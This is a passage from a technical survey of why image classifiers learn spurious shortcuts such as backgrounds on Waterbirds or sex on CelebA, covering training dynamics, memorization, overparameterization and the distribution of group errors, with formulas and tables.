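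All images pull with a strength of one half at the start. For the core part the pulls all agree, so it grows at a rate of β_c/2 towards the correct label. For the spurious part, a share α pulls one way and 1 − α the other, leaving a net share of 2α − 1. The spurious part therefore grows at β_s(2α − 1)/2 towards the label that usually accompanies the attribute. In majority images that label is correct and the two rates add up. In minority images it is wrong, so one is subtracted from the other:

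majority margin: ½ [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)]

minority margin: ½ [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)]

Theorem 1 follows from these rates. If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, then for a period from the start of training, majority margins are positive (loss below log 2) and minority margins are negative (loss above log 2). During this period the network does worse on minority images than before training. A difficulty score based on early losses will therefore rate minority images as hard even when they show the bird clearly.

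The table gives the initial rates for a core strength of 1 and a spurious strength of 2.

| Majority share | Growth of majority margin | Growth of minority margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| 95% | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| 99% | 1.48 | −0.48 |

The threshold is a majority share of 75%. At 95%, the majority margin grows at a rate of 1.4 while the minority margin falls at a rate of 0.4. A spurious feature can meet the condition only if it is stronger than the core feature. It has to be only 11% stronger at a majority share of 95%, but more than five times as strong at 60%.

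The theorem does not give the length of this period. Its margins are averages over random starting weights, and its losses are calculated from those average margins. Fazla and Hashemi also describe the average loss for the majority as below log 2. This doesn't quite follow, because the loss curve is convex, so with random starting outputs the average loss starts slightly above log 2.

A second theorem uses an approximation for the start of training to describe how these rates change. The growth of majority margins always slows. The core part's growth also slows, and for the strengths in the table and a majority share of 95%, it slows 2.6 times as fast as it would without the spurious feature. This is gradient starvation in the same model, since the spurious feature has no effect on the core part's initial growth rate but starts to reduce it immediately. Meanwhile, the fall in the minority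 margin is already slowing because minority images now have more influence on the gradient.

Real images differ in how strongly they show each feature, so Fazla and Hashemi also worked out a condition for individual images. Suppose the averages are as before, 1 for core strength and 2 for spurious strength, with a 95% majority. A minority image's margin falls at first if 1.8 times its own spurious strength exceeds its core strength. A waterbird of strength 1 on a faint, blurred land background of strength 0.5 doesn't meet this condition, so its margin rises from the start. Images in the same minority group can therefore vary a lot in difficulty.

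They tested the condition by training a linear model on artificial data with two inputs, the label multiplied by β_c and the attribute multiplied by β_s. They report that the model's behaviour changes where β_s(2α − 1) passes β_c. But this model's kernel contains the squares of the two multipliers, so by their theory the minority margin should start to fall once β_s²(2α − 1) exceeds β_c². With a 95% majority, the two thresholds for β_s/β_c are close (1.11 and 1.05), but with a 75% majority they are 2 and 1.41. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern better than the exact threshold.

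### A shortcut in a network that learns features

With a fixed kernel, the network's measure of similarity never changes, but real networks learn new features as they train. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can learn new features. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in most inputs and its opposite in the rest. All the other numbers are noise.

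The network has two layers, and its hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both layers are trained together, with new data in every batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases.

Phase Ia, the first phase, is very short. Each neuron has an incoming weight for the shortcut and an outgoing weight that determines which label it supports. The two weights start with random signs. Gradient descent moves the shortcut weight until its sign matches that of the outgoing weight, so by the end of this phase every neuron supports the label that the shortcut indicates.

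In Phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially, because each grows in proportion to its own size. The weights for the XOR signal grow the same way, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d (ignoring logarithms), which would be 100 for d = 10,000. It is smaller because the first two numbers affect a neuron's learning of XOR only when they determine whether the neuron is active, which is rare when there are many noisy inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut on almost every input, so it classifies nearly all of the majority correctly and nearly all of the minority incorrectly.

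Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority has large positive margins, and the minority has negative margins of about the same size. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more slowly. In Phase Ib, the XOR weights had only started further behind. Now their growth is also suppressed, because it is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the margins increase.

The main theorem covers a training run long enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority, with probability tending to 1.

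This result assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, though only Phase II needs this assumption. If the minority has a fixed share λ, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of about log((1 − λ)/λ), where the pulls from the two groups balance, and the suppression of XOR stops increasing. For a 5% minority that margin is 2.9, as in the earlier background calculation. Because the condition concerns a limit, we cannot use it to determine whether the 5% minority in Waterbirds is small enough for the theorem to be relevant.

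LaBonte and Muthukumar present evidence, which they call preliminary, about fixed minority shares. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500 when the minority was large enough. The shortcut weights grew and then shrank, but did not disappear. Some neurons came to specialise in XOR and others in the shortcut. In separate simulations with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly when the minority was large enough.

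They also derived a formula for how long the XOR signal takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised network with a single neuron. Measuring time as step size multiplied by the number of steps, and starting from a signal of 0.01, the formula gives about 11 for a minority share of 20%, 18 for 5%, 59 for 1% and 400 for 0.1%. In this network, the shortcut's lead is temporary for any fixed minority share, but it can last longer than a typical training run when the share is small.

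### Birds and backgrounds measured separately

Researchers can look for the same order of learning in photographs using Waterbirds, because its birds and backgrounds come from separate pictures. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on the full images. Every few passes through the data, they recorded the network's average output for the full landbird-on-land training images, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds levelled off much earlier than the output for the birds.

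This matches the theory, but the measurement covers only one group, in which both features indicate the same label. It doesn't show what happened to the 56 waterbirds on land, whose margins should have fallen at first. The network also trained only on complete pictures, so a bird cut out of its surroundings was an unfamiliar input, which may have weakened the response to birds throughout training.

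### Predictive features and easily extracted features

In Waterbirds, the background is simpler than the bird but a slightly worse predictor of the label. Researchers need to vary simplicity and predictiveness separately to find out how much each matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

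Their first experiments used artificial data with two features, encoded in lists of 100 numbers. The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%. They varied the shortcut's predictivity and made it more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

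When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that feature even if it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used the shapes' colours to encode two features. A ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape when both were equally predictive, and it was still biased towards that shape when it was less predictive. An image's background is usually larger than the object in front of it, so a classifier could favour the background because of its size alone.

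They then varied how predictive the background was in Waterbirds while keeping the bird 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. A similar experiment on CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and smiling as the attribute, had a similar result. The Bayes formula therefore underestimates how much the classifier relies on the attribute in these cases.

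The most direct evidence about availability comes from changing the images. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the mismatched images. These changes don't alter the correlation between background and label, so the number of mismatched images can't explain the improvement, and the size and colour of the background must also affect accuracy.

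Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and a measure of predictivity. By this rule, an 85% predictive shortcut outweighs a 90% predictive core feature if it is just over 1.24 times as available. Some of their experiments on number lists used a ratio of 64. But the derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the rule indicates the direction of the bias but not its size.

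Hermann and colleagues' theory predicts no bias in linear networks, whereas Lim and colleagues find one. The two results rest on different assumptions. Hermann and colleagues assume very little variance within each class and change the scale of the features. Lim and colleagues change the share of the data in each cluster and show that this share stops influencing the trained network when there is no variance. Real photographs of the same kind vary a great deal, so Lim and colleagues' assumption seems closer to practice.

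Lim and colleagues also measured availability in Waterbirds and CelebA by calculating how well a set of labels aligns with the components that a pretrained ResNet18 learns fastest. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels in both datasets. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on the test set and looking for a rule that matched them. A rule chosen this way is likely to be easy for the network to learn. The result therefore supports the claim that fast-learned components dominate the final predictions, but it is weaker evidence that networks always learn sex before hair colour.

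This matters for CelebA because sex isn't obviously the simpler feature. Blond hair is often a large patch of light colour, while recognising a man may require details of the face. Using a small convolutional network, Lim and colleagues found that the fastest-learned components respond to the edges of the face and the background rather than the hair. This is consistent with a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is sex.

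### Where the account breaks down

Under Theorem 1, an attribute that is harder to learn than the core feature cannot push minority margins below zero, but it may still slow learning of the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the difficulty of the spurious feature using parity functions, which multiply together a chosen set of inputs that are each +1 or −1. Parities of more inputs are harder to learn. They trained two-layer networks on unlimited fresh data and measured how long the networks took to learn the core feature. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one about as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. This is consistent with the second theorem of Fazla and Hashemi, since in their model any correlated attribute slows the core part to some degree.

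Weak correlations have much less effect. Qiu and colleagues found that the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until the correlation reached a certain strength, and then rose steeply. They suggest this is because the spurious feature's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above some level of correlation, and because the network has more trouble unlearning the spurious feature when the correlation is high.

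If the attribute is uncorrelated with the label, as darkness is in the cat and dog example, the pulls on it cancel out, so this account predicts that it causes no early errors. Rarity could still slow learning if cats look different enough in the dark to form a small cluster of their own. In the model of Lim and colleagues, the network learns the direction of such a cluster slowly, whatever its relation to the label.

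Networks can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this with staircase functions, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, and which they consider closer to real image features than parities are. This is a problem for debiasing methods such as Just Train Twice, which briefly train a first network and use its errors to identify minority examples. If that network has already learned part of the core feature, its errors can be a poor guide.

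A network that learns the spurious feature first may still learn the core feature later. In the parity experiments, networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature had a correlation strength of 0.99, although they also kept a representation of the spurious feature. Those networks received new examples throughout training, so they could reduce the loss on the minority only by learning the general rule. A network whose training set contains just 56 photographs of waterbirds on land trains on the same 56 repeatedly, and can fit them without learning a general rule.

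## Why a network can fit minority images without learning a general rule

The ResNet50 correctly classified nearly all of the blond men in CelebA's training set but misclassified most of those in the test set. The small weight that standard training gives blond men therefore can't fully explain the failure. The network learned the training examples in a way that didn't carry over to most new ones.

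A network can memorize an image by fitting it through details peculiar to that image, such as a shadow across a face or a particular arrangement of leaves. Large networks have ample capacity for this because they are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit every training image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that standard methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when the labels are completely random and there is no rule to learn.

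Memorizing an image also reduces its influence on training, because an image changes the weights less as the network becomes more confident about its label. Once the network has memorized a photo of a waterbird on land, that photo does little more to help it learn what waterbirds look like.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two versions of an artificial task. In both, a core feature always indicated the label, and a stronger spurious feature agreed with it in all but a minority of the training examples, 10%. In the second version, each example also had its own random numbers, which were unrelated to the label. Without these numbers, the model learned the spurious feature first but then came to rely on the core feature, and it classified new minority examples correctly. With them, it reached zero training loss by memorizing the minority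 examples, and it failed on new ones. The spurious feature matched the label equally often in both versions, so the correlation alone did not cause the failure.

### Larger models and upweighted minorities

A network with room to memorize could still learn the core feature and memorize only the images that feature gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied why networks often don't do this. They varied model size and divided each image's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups, minority and majority, counted equally.

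The CelebA experiment used a ResNet10 with widths from 1 to 96. In the Waterbirds experiment, each image was passed through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, its outputs were combined into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and only a logistic regression on those features was trained. A simulation used 3,000 artificial points, 90% of them in the majority group.

| Data | Small model | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of large models |
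|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | Best small model | 28.5% | About 55% |

The large models had no training errors, while the small ones misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images in CelebA and 17.7% in Waterbirds. Average test error fell as the models grew.

Small networks also do poorly on minority images under standard training. Without the extra weights, worst-group error was over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. A small model trained this way misclassifies many minority images because they have little effect on the average loss, while a large model fits them by memorizing them. Upweighting addresses the small model's errors but not the large model's memorization.

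A strong penalty on large weights restored much of the benefit of upweighting in large models. The penalized models no longer fitted all their training images, so they could not satisfy the upweighted loss by memorizing them. The same penalty did not help models with standard training.

### The cost of memorizing exceptions

In the simulation, each point had 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs, and the core inputs had 100 times the noise variance. Averaging a point's core inputs gives the wrong label for about 476 of the 3,000 points (16%). The spurious inputs reveal the attribute almost perfectly, but the attribute indicates the wrong label for the 300 minority points. A model that relies on the spurious inputs therefore has fewer exceptions to memorize.

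If the two groups are the same size, a model that uses only the shortcut gets 1,500 points wrong, and one that uses only the core inputs still gets about 476 wrong. With balanced groups, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models had lower worst-group error than any small one. The harm from larger models also disappeared when they replaced the spurious inputs with uninformative noise. The count of exceptions is only a rough guide, since a model can combine both kinds of input.

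To make the argument precise, they analysed a linear model whose input has a core feature, a spurious feature and N noise features. When the model can separate the training data, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty ends up, apart from its scale, at the weights w that solve

minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i

The solution is the model with the smallest weights for which every margin is at least 1. The group weights do not appear in this problem, so upweighting blond men does not change the final solution, provided the model can fit every training example.

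The model memorizes images through their noise features. If N is much larger than the number of images, the noise vectors of different images, each with squared length s, are almost perpendicular. Adding α times one image's noise vector to the weights changes the output for that image by αs and leaves the other outputs almost unchanged. Raising one image's margin by g requires an α of size g/s, which adds g²/s to the squared norm of the weights.

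Suppose the shortcut has no noise of its own. A model that gives it a weight of 1 has a margin of 1 on every majority image, as required, and −1 on every minority image. It must raise each minority margin by 2, at a cost of 4/s, so the squared norm is

1 + 4 × n_min / s

where n_min is the number of minority images. A model that uses only the core feature gets all groups equally right and equally wrong. If the core feature's noise has a variance of 1, it indicates the wrong label for 16% of images, and many more fall short of a margin of 1. Even with the best weight on the core feature, the average image then costs about 0.46/s.

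For 1,000 training images, the memorization costs compare as follows, in units of 1/s.

| Minority share | Shortcut plus exceptions | Core feature plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 460 |
| 5% | 200 | 460 |
| 10% | 400 | 460 |
| 20% | 800 | 460 |

Fitting the training images with the shortcut takes a smaller weight norm than fitting them with the core feature until the minority makes up about 11.5% of the images. The norm needed for the shortcut grows with the number of minority images, whereas the norm needed for the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues proved both growth relationships for a slightly noisy shortcut, and their full proof also covers models that mix the two features.

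Their main theorem is that a sufficiently overparameterized model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a model with no noise features, trained with upweighting, can misclassify less than one quarter. The theorem requires extreme conditions. The minority must be at most one image in 2,001 and contain at least 100 images, so the training set needs over 200,000. Waterbirds, by comparison, has 4,795 images and a 5% minority. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, but the simulation is better evidence that it matters at realistic proportions.

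Sagawa and colleagues also assume that a network relies on the shortcut because it is less noisy than the core feature. They acknowledge that a core feature could instead be accurate but too complex to learn easily. This may describe Waterbirds better, since a person can usually tell a duck from a crow whatever the background.

### Shortcuts beside a perfect core feature

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers use a shortcut even when the core feature always gives the right answer. They don't have to in the simplest case, where the core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the background is also +1 or −1. A core weight of 1 and a background weight of 0 give every image a margin of 1. Any weight on the background would lower one group's margin, so the smallest-norm solution ignores the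 background, however strongly it correlates with the label.

In real images, unlike in this example, core features take many forms. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to handwritten digits and found that the weight norm needed for a margin of 1 grew with the number of images. Using the bird to classify all 4,795 Waterbirds training images should therefore take larger weights than using it to classify only the 240 minority images. The classifier can keep its norm smaller by using the background to fit the majority and small weights on the core features to fit the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in required norms a geometric skew.

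Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority by core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit everyone that way. For a background of ±1, the weight on the background, w_sp, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

The background weight is at least 0.8 when r is 0.01 and at most 0.11 when r is 0.9. Swapping the background changes the margin by twice this weight, so an image with a margin of 1 is misclassified after the swap if the weight exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees a weight above 0.5 when r is below about 0.06. For intermediate values of r, the bounds don't narrow the weight much.

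Nagarajan and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the required norm grows because a larger sample contains more hard images, which take larger weights to fit. If so, training favors the shortcut because it lets the classifier fit difficult majority images without relying on their core features, and accuracy on minority images suffers. This is close to Sagawa and colleagues' argument, with difficult images in place of noisy ones.

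One of their experiments tested an attribute that was rare but unrelated to the label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, without regard to the animal. When they tinted every test picture green, a ResNet lost at least about 20 points of accuracy. The Bayes formula predicts no such penalty, as with darkness in the earlier cat and dog example. They trace the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. An attribute can therefore look independent of the label in a count of images even when the pixels that encode it are correlated with the label.

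#### Training that stops too soon

A second problem, called statistical skew, is that even in the simple example where the best solution ignores the background, training approaches that solution very slowly. Suppose the loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, and the background matches the label in a share p of the images. The background weight settles at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where the gradients from the matching and non-matching images cancel. For p = 0.95, this is 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. If training time is measured as step size times number of steps, the background weight is still about 24% of the core weight at time 1,000 and 11% at time 1,000,000.

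In this example, the core weight stays larger than the background weight, so the classifier labels both groups correctly. The remaining background weight can still cause errors on new images with weaker core evidence or a more prominent background.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying images. They made two versions of every picture in a set, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a mismatched feature, then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the smallest-norm solution stays the same. Yet networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added. The two groups contained the same underlying pictures, so the difference came from frequency alone, not from stranger or more difficult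 content in the minority.

### Penalties that favour the shortcut

A preference for small weights can lead a model to use a shortcut even without memorization. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression, in which the model predicts a number, with squared error as the loss. The label depends only on the core features and noise. They measure spurious reliance as the covariance between an image's original label and the model's output after the core part is replaced with an unrelated one. For a picture of a boat on blue water, this amounts to replacing the boat with a truck and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat".

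With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. A ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, can make the model rely on it. Suppose there is unlimited data with one core and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. If the correct core weight is 1, the solution without a penalty is (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, it becomes about (0.73, 0.23). The penalty moves some weight to the spurious feature because the two features are nearly interchangeable and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights, which removes the reliance but also the model's accuracy.

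Bombari and Mondelli then proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where spurious reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. The test data here have the same correlations as the training data, so as long as boats tend to appear on blue water in both, some use of the blue background goes with better predictions. The earlier plumage example had a similar result, but there the reason was that the core features were ambiguous even to an ideal classifier. In the regression, a penalty helps because the model estimates its weights from a limited number of noisy examples, but the penalty also brings some spurious reliance.

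Their last result concerns overparameterized models, using a network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. When this network is much wider than the number of training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if training included no such penalty. The size of the implicit penalty depends on the number of inputs, the number of examples and the shape of the activation function. In one experiment, it was about 0.05 for tanh, a common activation, and 0.005 for a nearly linear one, and only the tanh network clearly relied on the spurious feature.

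Without an explicit penalty, the formula for the hidden penalty doesn't include the network's width, so making a wide network wider should not increase its reliance on the shortcut. That fits the flat worst-group error that Sagawa and colleagues found under standard training, although regression on Gaussian data is very different from classifying faces.

Sagawa and colleagues found that explicit penalties reduced worst-group error only when minority images were upweighted. With upweighting, relying on the shortcut keeps the loss high if the model cannot memorize those images. The penalties did not help under standard training, which is compatible with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that they increased spurious reliance in that setting.

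### When memorization is necessary

Memorization has so far appeared only as a way for a network to avoid learning the rule. Feldman argues that it can be necessary for good accuracy. He defines the memorization of a training image as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on image i after training with it) − P(correct on image i after training without it)

A score near 1 means that the network gets the image right only if it has trained on it.

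In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. "Bird", for example, includes different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear exactly once in a training set of n images. If one of these single images comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, similar images will probably appear in the test data, and memorizing its label helps classify them. If it comes from a far rarer subpopulation, or is a one-off oddity, memorizing it barely improves accuracy. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learning algorithm has to memorize both kinds of image to benefit from the useful ones.

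For each image that is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set, failing to fit it raises a model's expected error rate by at least τ₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 training images and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training images, and about 17% of the training images are the only ones from their subpopulations. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these images has an error rate about 7 points higher.

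Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the same effect in real photographs. They trained thousands of ResNet50s, each on a random 70% of the data, because removing images one at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. From this they calculated a memorization score for the image and estimated how much it improved accuracy on each test image.

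About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but images that many people would discard as outliers or labelling errors improved test accuracy more than average images did.

Feldman and Zhang then selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image was memorized and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of its test images, and CIFAR-100 had 1,015, involving 8.9%. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points,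 and nearly all of that drop came from the paired test images.

Some of these pairs are artefacts of data collection. Influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100. But over 80% of the influences were below that level, and those pairs mostly showed similar objects in separate photographs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail (2025)* reports support from language tasks as well, but describes the theory's applicability beyond long-tailed settings as unclear.

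### Near twins and general rules

Feldman reaches the opposite conclusion about memorization from Sagawa and colleagues, largely because they make different assumptions about how memorizing one image affects predictions for others. In Feldman's model, fitting one member of a subpopulation improves predictions for the rest, and no rule learned from other subpopulations predicts their label. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the noise vectors of different images are nearly at right angles, so memorizing one image does not help classify any other. The model could instead learn an available rule that works for every group, but it memorizes images in place of learning that rule.

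A network may need to memorize some rare photographs, but it could recognize others using a general rule. Suppose a training set contains one picture of a bobsled seen from above. If ordinary bobsled pictures don't help with that view, the network can only recognize similar pictures by memorizing this one. For a duck on a forest floor, the training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, and a network that had learned their shape could recognize the duck without having seen any waterbird on land. If it instead memorizes the duck by the leaves around it, that won't help it recognize another duck on different leaves.

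So memorization helps when the test data contain an image very similar to the rare one, and fails when it replaces a rule that the network could have learned from more common images. Bayat and colleagues similarly distinguish "good" memorization, in which a model learns the true function and memorizes the remaining noise, from "bad" memorization, in which it memorizes instead of learning the function. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition (2025)* suggests an intermediate case, in which a model combines memorized rare features with others it has learned.

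The same network presumably memorizes some minority images that help it recognise others and some that don't. Neither a high memorization score nor perfect training accuracy distinguishes the two, because these measures describe only the training image. *SoK (2023)*, a review of research on memorization, notes that many memorized images have no significant effect on any test image. Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates would be a better guide for a minority group, since they measure whether memorizing one blond man helps the network recognise any other.

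Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorization will reduce accuracy most for underrepresented subpopulations, because classifying them correctly depends on it. But where a network has memorized minority images instead of learning a general rule, limiting memorization could improve its accuracy on the minority.

### Looking for memorization inside the network

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts of a network that memorize minority images. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off up to three of its channels, chosen by the size of their weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups but by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups. Fine-tuning the network to depend less on such channels raised worst-group test accuracy by 16.9 points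 on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA.

You and colleagues conclude that a few neurons memorize the minority. However, the network they examined correctly classified only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land in its training set, so it had not memorized most of the landbirds on water. The largest drop in accuracy corresponds to 22 of 184 landbirds. Minority images often have small margins, so almost any change to the network can easily change how it classifies them. By the researchers' description, the fine-tuning also implicitly rebalances the loss, which could explain part of the gain.

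In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) searched a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA for the smallest set of neurons they could remove to change its answer on one training image while preserving its answers on others. Changing the answer took fewer removals for images of blond men than for images of other groups. For about 75% of the images of blond men they tested, removing the neurons tied to that image improved accuracy on new images of blond men. This is more direct evidence of harm than a drop in training accuracy, because it concerns images the network had not seen.

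Their method, FairDropout, tries to confine memorization to neurons that can be discarded. It divides a layer into two parts:

- Every training image uses the "generalizing" neurons, for example 20% of the layer.
- Each image also has its own fixed, random selection of the remaining "memorizing" neurons, and the network uses only those when it trains on that image.

At test time, the network runs without any memorizing neurons. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at around 45% with those neurons active and around 80% without them. The method needs no group labels in the training set.

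The gain was smaller in a benchmark that tuned every method, including standard training, by its accuracy on the worst class.

| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 82.1% | 85.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% |

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the share of generalizing neurons. In a separate test on CelebA, it was 71.7% when these neurons made up 20% of the layer and 56.1% when they made up half, well below the tuned standard network's accuracy.

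The discarded neurons also may not hold memories of individual images. In the first CelebA experiment, each image used 20% of the memorizing neurons, so each of those neurons was trained on about 32,500 photographs. In the linear theory, discarding memorized details after training would not help with new minority images, because those details affect only the images they came from, and the shortcut would remain. FairDropout probably works as well as it does because the discarded neurons also carry part of the shortcut, or because the training procedure changes what the other neurons learn. Nanfack and Belilovsky leave open whether the generalizing neurons are free of memorization, and they cite Feldman's theory as a reason to expect that removing memorization will not help on every dataset.

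## How errors are distributed across groups

A network that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors on it. To study training errors, researchers therefore stop the training early or prevent the network from fitting every image, and then count the errors in each group. For a group g in a training set of n images, the usual measures are:

precision = errors in g / all errors

recall = errors in g / images in g

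enrichment = precision / (images in g / n)

Precision here is a group's share of the errors, and recall is the group's error rate. An enrichment above 1 means the group makes up a larger share of the errors than of all examples.

Enrichment also equals the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, which limits how high it can go. If a network misclassifies 10% of all images, even a group it always misclassifies has an enrichment of only 10.

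### Errors in Waterbirds and CelebA

The clearest direct count comes from Liu and colleagues, whose method uses one network's errors to decide which images to emphasise when training another. The first network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it for 60 passes through the data on Waterbirds and one pass on CelebA, with a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights. They chose these settings because the resulting errors helped improve worst-group accuracy, so a network stopped at an arbitrary point might make less concentrated errors.

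The published figures include enrichment for every group, and precision and recall for the worst group. They imply about 257 errors in Waterbirds and 14,000 in CelebA. The table's columns for share of errors and training error rate are calculated from these figures and the group counts.

| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Share of errors | Training error rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
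| **Waterbirds** | | | | | |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 27% | 37% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 53% | 13% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 10.44 | 9% | 94.7% | 47.2% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 5.42 | 76% | 46% | 89.1% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 0.32 | 13% | 3% | 99.3% |
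| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 95.1% |

The test accuracies come from a separately tuned standard network, with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty. Blond men have a higher training error rate than waterbirds on land but a lower enrichment, because the CelebA network made more errors overall. This capped enrichment at about 12, compared with 19 for Waterbirds.

Birds on mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set and about 46% of the errors. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA and 9% of the errors. These groups are heavily over-represented among the errors, but most errors in both datasets come from other groups.

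Most of the remaining errors come from images that pair the rarer label with its usual attribute (waterbirds on water and blond women). Liu and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance. Waterbirds are 23% of the training images but 72% of the errors, and blond people are 15% of the images but about 85% of the errors.

Error rates still vary widely with the attribute when the label is held fixed. The error rate for waterbirds is 13% on water and 87.5% on land, while for landbirds it is 0.1% on land and 37% on water. Among blond people, it is 46% for women and 95% for men.

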